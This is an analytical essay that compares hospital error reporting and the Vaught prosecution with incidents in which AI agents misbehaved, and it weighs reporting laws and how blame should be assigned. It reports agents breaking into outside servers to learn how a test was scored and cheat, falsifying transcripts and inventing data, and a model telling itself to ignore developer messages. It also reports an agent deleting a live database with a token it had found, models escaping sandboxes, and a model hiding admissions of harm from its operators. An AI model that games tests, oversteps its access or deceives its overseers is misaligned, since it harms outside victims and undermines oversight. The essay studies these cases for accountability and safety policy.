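A report can be useful even if most similar events go unreported. If a nurse reports that two drugs come in nearly identical bottles, the pharmacy can separate them without knowing how many patients received the wrong one. The nurse can also describe conditions on the ward at the time, which are seldom recorded in a chart. The administrators in the first audit gave this as their main reason for relying on reports.

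Reports give no rate, and they can also mislead about which injuries are most common. In the first audit, staff had reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related injuries. A hospital that set its priorities by counting reports would spend too much on falls. Administrators also said they couldn't tell whether a rise in reports meant more injuries or better reporting.

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines.

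The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration but has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must report accidents to a separate investigating board.

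A nurse's report normally goes to the nurse's employer. American hospitals can pass reports on in confidence, but the reports go to many separate safety organisations instead of one national office, which makes it harder for a hospital in Ohio to learn from a near miss in Texas.

Copying the aviation system would probably solve only part of the hospitals' problem. A pilot who descends below the assigned altitude usually knows something has gone wrong, but a nurse may see a patient's infection after surgery as bad luck, and a promise of immunity won't prompt a report if the nurse doesn't think there was an incident. The aviation system also doesn't produce an incident rate, because its reports are voluntary. Airlines can get a rate from recorders that log every flight, and those recordings are more like an AI agent's transcripts than a hospital's incident forms.

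### AI incidents in the news

The best-known public lists of AI incidents depend mainly on journalists. The AI Incident Database collects news reports and groups those about the same event under one number. The Hugging Face break-in is Incident 1604, with 12 reports, and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website is Incident 1707, with six. The number of reports measures press coverage, not severity, and an event is listed only if someone makes it public.

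The OECD's monitor uses AI to sort news stories into incidents and hazards. One entry, *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026), covers research that found few agents come with published safety information. The monitor classed the story as a hazard because harm could plausibly follow, although nobody had reported any. That fits the OECD's definition, but it means the hazard count could rise because of more published warnings as well as more dangerous events.

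Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is stricter. Each record needs a retrieved source and a supporting quotation, and the registry separates cases of real harm from those in which researchers showed only that harm was possible. Enkrypt AI warns that the registry has no figures for how many agents are in use and that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

METR keeps a narrower list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, limited to cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It had 44 cases, 25 of which involved both exceeding the task and some form of deception. Such a list is useful for finding examples of misalignment, but it would leave out an honest misunderstanding, even one that wiped a company's database.

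### OpenAI reports on itself

Developers know about many events that never reach the news. In September 2026 outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

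It published the framework on 16 September, with six first reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them.

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself into summaries of its own work, including instructions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, tried to hide mistakes and invented missing data.
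- A model looked for other people's leaked access keys and, when it still couldn't get the company earnings it needed, made them up.
- Models twice uploaded files to public websites without asking the user.
- Agents in separate training tasks used an internal system to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public websites, although their instructions were to use only local files.

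Most of these would be errors or near misses in a hospital, and an aviation-style system would collect reports of them. Other developers can check whether their own agents do the same things. But OpenAI chose the six cases, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. Axios's sources had described tens of thousands of problematic incidents across the industry in the same month.

Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving outsiders, take longer, partly because publishing too soon could expose a victim's unrepaired weakness to other attackers. But the firmest deadlines therefore apply to the cases least likely to have affected outsiders.

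The time limits also mostly don't cover how long an event can go unnoticed or unflagged. One of the uploads happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

### What the laws require

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken out of a test. The main legal duties come from three states and the European Union.

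| Law | In force | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025 | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" |

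The laws cover only the most powerful models. California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, so the reporting duty applies to it.

What a developer must report is narrower than the names suggest. California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

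1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
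4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind can apply when nobody has been harmed, which makes it the nearest thing in the law to a near miss.

The EU counts an incident as serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The PocketOS deletion might qualify if a 30-hour outage counts as serious harm to property, but deleting the wrong file would not if the user restored it from a backup.

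### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test case for these rules because OpenAI has published a detailed timeline. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They were meant to work alone and without internet access, and some of their tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues, whose investigation METR published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had intended them to have. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

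Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this did not improve their scores. Most already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had got it.

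OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs before the attack. The dates below come from the technical report by OpenAI.

| 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the hacking test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
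| 5 July | An internal system had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the system offline, told its maker about a flaw the next day, and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity on internal systems | Began stopping the test and investigated |
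| 20 July | Credentials the agents had collected matched some that Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in | Told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

On 17 July, then, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about an attack by OpenAI's own agents.

The decision on 27 June resembles the most common failures in the hospital audits. OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack things, so the responders may have seen suspicious activity there as an expected side effect. The warning seems clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Still, responders knew that agents were communicating through a system meant for something else, and the people with the authority to ask what this meant for safety did not understand it.

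The 6 July report gave another company, the system's maker, the information to repair a flaw, as a good incident report should. It didn't protect Hugging Face, because the agents found other flaws within days.

OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the test might have stopped on 27 June if the alert had been rated that severe.

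Almost everything known about the missed signs comes from OpenAI. The company set the dates that METR's investigators could study, starting on 26 June, and its handling of the incident was outside their remit. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour from 7 July.

### Did any law require a report?

California's law probably didn't clearly require a report. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the clause about deception might apply. The agents did research ways to falsify their own transcripts, and succeeded on a small scale. But they were trying to fool the test's grader, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this is different from subverting the company's controls. The state's lawyers could answer that the agents had also broken through the barriers around the test, and that a hacking test isn't designed to provoke deception. Both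 sides would then have to argue over whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the law's threshold. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition, so their laws would leave the same doubt.

OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether the company had to report it, because the break-in doesn't obviously fit any of the harms in the Act's definition. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

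Shorter deadlines would have made little difference, because OpenAI told the public one day after connecting its agents to the attack, already within New York's 72-hour limit. But if the clock had started on 27 June, when responders first traced the activity to the test, New York's deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the agents began attacking Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. However, on 27 June there was no injury, no known outside victim and nothing that the laws clearly cover. To help, a rule would have had to cover near misses, and staff would have had to recognise the activity as one.

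### Mandatory or voluntary, confidential or public

The case for compulsory reporting is that developers have been slow to report voluntarily. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the intrusion into its website for health insurance statistics, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

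Victims shouldn't have to depend on a developer's goodwill to learn that someone has broken into their systems. A duty to tell them promptly would be easier to apply than California's definition, because it wouldn't require anyone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Developers could also tell victims before finishing a full investigation. OpenAI admits it should not have waited for one in Australia.

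Near misses are different, because there may be no victim to tell and the developer may be the only one who knows. Requiring developers to publish every near miss would penalise those that search hardest for them. Confidential reports to a body that can't punish developers would avoid much of this problem, and the body could warn other developers about new kinds of failure, as NASA does for airlines. The main drawback is that the public has to trust a process it can't see.

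California requires developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027, the office is to publish an anonymised summary each year. If the definition stays this narrow, the first summary could contain few incidents or none, and we would learn very little from it about how agents behave.

Researchers at Stanford proposed in 2025 that governments build an adverse event reporting system for AI, drawing on those in other industries. They argued that the system could start small and expand, and that it would show legislators where new rules were needed. Starting small seems sensible, given how badly hospitals and their staff understood the larger systems they had. A government could begin with a short list of clear-cut events, such as an agent entering an outsider's system, deleting data without permission or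 disabling a monitor, and add to it as new failures appear.

Voluntary investigations can put pressure on investigators to avoid harsh criticism. METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, because the developer couldn't respond to criticism by refusing the next request.

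METR has also proposed that developers log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder. The log is more important than the investigations. On 27 June, the activity in OpenAI's test might not have qualified as serious, but someone who saw it logged alongside the observations from late May would have had a better chance of spotting the pattern.

Neither a reporting law nor an accident log would show how many accidents went unreported. Hospitals had legal duties, reporting systems and in some cases financial penalties, but the gaps became visible only when the Inspector General found the injuries independently and then looked for the reports. Regulators could do the same with AI developers. If outside reviewers read a random sample of coding transcripts and found 50 in which an agent had damaged a user's files, and the developer's log contained 20 of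 them, the log would be capturing about 40% of such accidents. Break-ins are too rare for a random sample, so reviewers would do better to start with the victims. They could, for instance, ask security companies for intrusions that looked like the work of AI agents and check whether any developer had reported them.

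## The Vaught prosecution and responsibility for mistakes

In October 2018 an anonymous caller told the US government that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, had not reported a fatal drug error. The call led to a federal inspection and eventually to a criminal trial, in which a jury convicted the nurse who made the error, RaDonda Vaught, of negligent homicide. Vaught had never denied giving the patient the wrong drug, but people disagreed about how much of the responsibility was hers and how much was the hospital's. People now have much the same argument when an AI agent deletes a database or breaks into a stranger's computer.

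### The wrong drug

Charlene Murphey, 75, came to Vanderbilt on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was alert and waiting for a scan, but she was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. A doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. The times are in *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), an inspection report by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services.

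| 26 December 2017 | |
|---|---|
| 2:47 pm | The order for Versed reaches the medication cabinet |
| 2:49 pm | A pharmacist approves it |
| 2:59 pm | Vaught takes vecuronium from the cabinet instead |
| 3:29 pm | Staff call an emergency team to the scanning area |

Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious. Murphey died the next day, after her family decided to withdraw care.

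Vaught was helping wherever the unit needed her that day and training a new nurse. To find Versed, she typed "VE" into the cabinet, but it listed drugs by their generic names, and the generic name for Versed is midazolam. When Versed didn't appear, she used an override that opened a much longer list, typed "VE" again and took the first drug she saw. She told investigators that she had read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but had not rechecked the name. Versed is a liquid and needs no mixing. UF Health's *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), a review by a Florida hospital group, adds that the vial's cap carried a warning about a paralysing agent. According to Medical Brief, prosecutors counted at least five warnings or pop-ups that Vaught had overlooked or bypassed. After the injection she left Murphey with a radiology technician and went to her next task.

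The hospital had also made the mistake easier. A bar-code reader would probably have caught the wrong drug, but the imaging area didn't have one. Vanderbilt's policy listed vecuronium as especially dangerous but included no instructions for monitoring a patient who had received it.

Overrides are meant for emergencies, but Vaught said Vanderbilt's nurses used them every day, even to get a bag of fluids, because a new computer system was slowing the cabinets. *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*, from KFF Health News, reports that a former colleague who testified for the prosecution confirmed the delays and said nurses could use overrides to get around them. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the problem had ended weeks before the error. A delay doesn't seem to have caused this error, because the pharmacist had approved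 the Versed ten minutes before and a search for midazolam would have found it.

### What happened to the nurse and to the hospital

Vaught admitted the error to Murphey's doctors as soon as a colleague identified the vial. A hospital official told the federal inspectors that staff had been open with the family too. But Vanderbilt did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it to. A Vanderbilt doctor apparently told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of bleeding and that any medication error was "hearsay", according to WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say*. The death certificate listed the death as natural. The hospital fired Vaught and reached a settlement that barred the family from discussing the death publicly.

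Vanderbilt fixed part of the problem privately. On 1 March 2018 it stopped nurses from getting vecuronium by override, though it left a similar drug, rocuronium, available for emergencies. After inspectors found that its patients were in immediate danger, it also required nurses to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to find any of these drugs, so that nobody looking for Versed would come across one by accident. The government accepted the hospital's plan on 29 November 2018, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018). Other hospitals could have made the same change months earlier if Vanderbilt had told anyone about the accident.

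Tennessee's health department first closed Vaught's case without action, then reversed itself, and the nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. The department never disciplined the hospital, Vanderbilt. A state investigator testified that the department thought Vanderbilt carried "a heavy burden of responsibility", but that in her own criminal investigation she had looked only at Vaught.

In March 2022 the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide and convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that the judge gave her three years' probation, after which the court would erase the conviction. Hundreds of protesters, many of them nurses, cheered outside. One nurse said she would no longer override a cabinet for anything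 beyond basic saline, even if patients had to wait.

UF Health contrasts the Vaught case with a death at its own hospital. Sebastian Ferrero, aged three, needed 5.75 grams of arginine for a growth hormone study. The pharmacy sent 60 grams in two bottles labelled "1 of 2" and "2 of 2", and the nurse, who had calculated the right dose, gave him both. The hospital told the parents, the medical examiner and the state what had happened. Nobody faced charges or lost a licence, and the staff returned to work. UF Health has an interest in praising its own response, and the Ferrero nurse had gone past fewer warnings than Vaught. But both nurses meant to give the right treatment and gave a fatal one, and the consequences for them were very different.

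### People or systems

The surgeon Lucian Leape had criticised the usual response to such accidents in *Error in Medicine* (1994). He argued that hospitals expected doctors and nurses to be perfect, so people hid their mistakes and nobody learned from them. In *Human error* (2000), James Reason called this response the person approach, which attributes an error to the individual's carelessness or forgetfulness and tries to prevent the next one with warnings, discipline or retraining.

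Both men preferred the system approach, which is to assume that even good people make mistakes and to look for the conditions that make mistakes likely or harmful. Reason pointed out that the same circumstances tend to provoke the same error in different people, so removing one person leaves the next exposed to the same circumstances. Errors with vecuronium fit this pattern. According to safety guidance that the federal inspectors cited, the most common error with paralysing drugs is to give one when something else was intended.

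Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each safeguard has holes, which open, close and move around, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice briefly line up. Some holes are active failures, such as picking up the wrong vial. Others are latent conditions that managers or designers may have created years before, such as a missing bar-code reader.

Suppose a hospital has five checks against giving the wrong drug: a pharmacist, a warning on the cabinet, a bar-code reader, the nurse reading the label, and someone watching the patient. If each misses one error in ten and they fail independently, one error in 100,000 gets past all five. In Murphey's case, the override skipped the pharmacist, there was no bar-code reader, and no nurse was watching. That left the cabinet warning and the label, which together would miss one error in 100 if they failed independently.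 But a nurse who is already sure the drug is Versed may ignore both for the same reason, and then the figure is closer to one in ten.

### When blame is fair

Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, both prominent in patient safety, replied in 2009 that "no blame" was right for innocent slips but not for everything. Some doctors kept ignoring rules such as hand washing after their hospitals had trained them and put disinfectant by every door. Wachter and Pronovost thought such people should face penalties, including a short suspension, if the rule mattered, staff knew it, and the hospital had made it practical to follow. Their argument gives little support to Vaught's prosecution, because they had in mind people who repeatedly refuse to follow a workable rule, and nurses at Vanderbilt seem to have used overrides with the hospital's knowledge.

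Many hospitals now use rules known as "just culture" to decide when blame is fair. They come largely from David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety. In 2001 he distinguished human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violations, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021). A later version, which the online course provider Sophia adapts from his work, has three categories.

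| Behaviour | What it means | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A slip or lapse that the person did not intend | Console the person and change the conditions |
| At-risk behaviour | A choice whose risk the person thinks is small or justified | Coach the person |
| Reckless behaviour | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Punish the person |

The outcome of a mistake is not supposed to affect its category. A nurse who mixes up two vials has made the same error whether the patient dies or sleeps for an hour.

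Safety specialists still disagree about Vaught. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Barbara Olson on using a system of workplace justice to support safety*, Olson sees a series of human errors and at-risk choices, and finds it hard to conclude that Vaught consciously disregarded a risk she could see at the time. She adds that people often call an act reckless because its outcome was terrible, the same bias that Caplan and colleagues found among anaesthetists. A contributor to ICD10monitor's *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse* argues that just culture protects only people who respect basic safeguards, and that Vaught's behaviour was at-risk, reckless or both.

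Olson's reading seems better. Vaught didn't heed many warnings, but little suggests that she noticed them and carried on anyway. The jury also rejected the charge of recklessness, and under Marx's three categories only recklessness should be punished. Criminal negligence doesn't require that the person knew of the risk, so a court can convict someone whom a hospital following Marx's categories would coach.

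One way to check such a judgement is the substitution test, which Reason helped to popularise. It involves imagining a colleague of similar training and experience in the person's place, with only the knowledge the person had at the time. If the colleague might well have done the same, blaming the individual is unfair and will probably not prevent the next accident.

The test of whether a colleague would have done the same gives different results for different acts of Vaught's. A colleague could easily have used the override, since others did. Most colleagues would probably have noticed the powder, the cap or the name on the vial, or else deaths like Murphey's would be much more common. But this is guesswork, because nobody can put a hundred unsuspecting nurses through that afternoon. The test also excuses any bad habit that everyone shares.

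### The deleted database

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives a detailed account of the April 2026 accident. Some coverage wrongly treated Cursor, the coding tool PocketOS was using, as part of Anthropic, which supplied only the model. Cursor is a separate San Francisco company (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

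The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when some login details failed to match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a storage unit) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups. The next morning, car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

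| | What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and used a token meant for something else | Anthropic, and Cursor through its own guardrails |
| **Permissions** | A token that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses could delete live data, and the command took effect at once | Railway, and PocketOS if it had chosen a narrower token |
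| **Backup design** | Deleting the volume also removed access to its backups | Railway |
| **User** | The token was in a file the agent could read, and PocketOS had no recent backup elsewhere | PocketOS |

Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and steered people towards too much access. Crane's complaint is partly right, because the narrower tokens were limited to a workspace or a project, not to a single task such as managing web addresses. Abdelwahab also says Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the customer has all its data back.

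A more cautious model, a token with narrower permissions or a delay on deletions could each have prevented the loss on its own. Causes like these don't add up to 100%, so it makes little sense to say that the model was, for instance, 40% to blame. Any division into shares is a decision about fairness rather than a measurement.

A second Railway customer's accident provides a rough substitution test. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, the customer sent the same kind of command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and deleted the one with the live data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through Railway's website. The post doesn't say whether an agent was involved. Either way, without that delay, more than one careful user could lose data like this. Railway's documentation had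 already warned that such deletions were permanent, but Railway added the delay only after the PocketOS accident.

The agent's actions are harder to excuse than Antjanlaban's. Antjanlaban meant to delete a volume and chose the wrong one, whereas PocketOS's agent had not been told to delete anything and went looking for a token. Most human contractors would probably have asked first. To test this properly, someone would have to give many agents the same task and files and count how many deleted the volume. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the PocketOS case, though it would be fairly cheap.

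### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic first blamed its own incidents mainly on the system, in particular the misconfigured internet connection. On 30 July 2026, after finding that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had gone too far by publishing its malicious package. But the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic took as grounds for cautious optimism.

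In September, after a longer investigation and the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic described two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, which Anthropic defines as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

Mythos 5 provided the most worrying evidence. It needed a phone number to open an email account, and to pay for one it tried to use credentials for payment companies and looked for cryptocurrency. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might be. The figure had fallen to around 15% by about action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, although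 the evidence that the internet was real had not weakened.

When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or did less in only 7%. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge harm (27% versus 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different fault. When Anthropic questioned it during the attack, its answers identified the target as a real company 89% of the time and claimed permission 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, the model's answers acknowledged every time that it had none. In reruns of key moments, it questioned ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

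Opus 4.7's attack resembles what Marx calls at-risk behaviour, since the model treated a risky act as justified. Mythos 5's behaviour is closer to recklessness, but Marx uses that word for conscious disregard of a risk, while Anthropic uses it for a pattern of behaviour. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools for reading the model's internal activity found signs that the internet was real at 19% of the points where the model called it simulated, but those tools can produce false findings. Nobody yet knows whether the model consciously disregarded the risk, or exactly what that would mean for a model.

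Anthropic is least concerned about the January incident, in which a software fault kept an early Claude Opus 4.6 from giving up. A system explanation fits that case best, though the model rarely considered that the machines might belong to an outsider.

The July explanation was incomplete rather than false. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. It now adds that a safe model should behave well when another safeguard fails, and these models didn't.

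### Running the substitution test

Anthropic could test models in a situation like the one Mythos 5 had faced, but nobody could run such a test for Vaught. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking task in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and tested eight models on it. It also built ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

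| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking task | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking task, most substitutes did not do what Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 did serious harm more than twice as often as any other model, far too large a gap to be chance in 150 runs, so the bad setup alone can't explain its behaviour. But the setup also mattered, because every other model did serious harm in at least 12% of runs. Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 would still have left a nearly one in three risk of serious harm.

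In the sandbox tasks, Mythos 5's behaviour was closer to normal for its family. Anthropic describes it as the worst model there too, but the company's chart gives Sonnet 4.6 a higher rate, and several older models had rates nearly as high. A model's fault can therefore be unusual in one kind of task and common in another.

As with Anthropic's other simulations, the models might behave better on the real internet. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

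The result of the substitution test also depends on which models serve as colleagues. All eight models come from one developer and probably share much of their training. If all of them had done serious harm in 80% of runs, the test would have cleared Mythos 5, although the result would have been far more alarming. Adding models from other developers would help. So would putting human security testers through the same exercise, to show what a competent professional does when the target disappears and the internet turns out to be open.

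### Where the comparison with a nurse fails

A nurse's dangerous habit threatens only that nurse's patients. If the habit kills one patient in every 100,000 injections, a nurse who gives 1,000 injections a year will probably retire without killing anyone. An AI model with an equally rare fault, doing a million jobs a day, would cause ten accidents a day. All four runs of Opus 4.7 that found the company with the familiar name attacked it. A second copy of the same model is also a poor safeguard against the first, because it has the same weaknesses.

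Reason argued for changing the conditions people work in partly because nobody can change human nature. But developers can change a model's dispositions, at least to some extent. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that had received more training on when to accept failure and respect limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, biased reasoning averaged 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the version with more training. Focusing on the individual is therefore more reasonable with models than with nurses, provided the aim is to repair the model rather than condemn it.

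Retraining doesn't fit any of the responses in Marx's table. Coaching is the closest, but a model can't object to bad retraining the way a nurse can object to bad coaching. Retraining isn't punishment, since nobody has shown that a model minds it or that it deters other models. It also differs from a system fix such as moving vecuronium to a different screen, because it changes the model itself, sometimes in unintended ways.

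Punishing nurses discourages them from admitting mistakes, and training could have a similar effect on models. Mythos 5 already admitted less when it thought its operators would read the answer. Penalising models for admitting harm may teach them not to report it, which would make later accidents harder to investigate.

The largest difference between Vaught's case and an AI accident is that an AI developer makes the model involved, while Vanderbilt only employed Vaught. Blaming the system in her case moved attention from an employee to a powerful institution that had escaped punishment. When an AI developer blames the system, it may move attention from one of its products to another, or to a contractor. Anthropic built the models, commissioned the tests and chose to run them without its usual safeguards.

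Anthropic had also made an earlier decision that Reason would have called a latent condition. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included early exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting this. The other left them out, partly because Anthropic had weak evidence that they made models lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. The model's part in the accident therefore also traces back to a choice by its developer.

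### Who should answer for an agent's mistake

Some accounts focus on the agent itself, such as the OECD monitor's machine-written entry on PocketOS, which attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". That fairly describes one cause, but an agent has no licence to lose and no money, so the rental firms could not get compensation if the agent alone were responsible.

Others hold the user partly responsible. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* traces the loss partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to live systems. Users choose what an agent can reach, and they profit from its work, much as an employer profits from its staff's. But Crane says PocketOS never knew the token could delete anything, and a small company can't inspect a model's training.

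Crane mainly blames the companies that connect agents to live systems. He attributes the accident to failures by Cursor and Railway and to the design of the backups, and leaves the model's share of responsibility for a later article. He argues that written instructions to an agent are "advisory, not enforcing", so the software that carries out a deletion should require a confirmation that an agent can't supply. This check would protect customers whichever model they used, but it would also make agents slower and less useful, so companies are tempted to leave it out.

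Anthropic took the broadest responsibility, at least in words. In July it cited blameless postmortems, in which staff examine a failure without looking for a culprit, and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This practice helps engineers speak freely inside a company. But a company can't excuse itself from blame on behalf of the strangers whose systems its models entered, just as Vanderbilt couldn't settle its responsibility to the public by privately changing a medication cabinet.

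The simplest rule for compensation would make whoever ran the agent liable to outsiders first, and let that party recover money from others who contributed to the harm. Victims would not have to work out which part of the system had failed. PocketOS would be liable to the rental firms and could then pursue Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. Anthropic ran the agents in the security tests, so it would be liable to the organisations they attacked, and would settle any dispute with its testing partner separately.

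Punishment should depend on what people knew when they made their decisions, and Marx's categories apply as well to developers as to nurses. Anthropic's choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 looks like at-risk behaviour, because it had some evidence of a drawback and judged it acceptable. If a developer made the same choice now, knowing the results of these incidents, it would be fairer to call the choice reckless.
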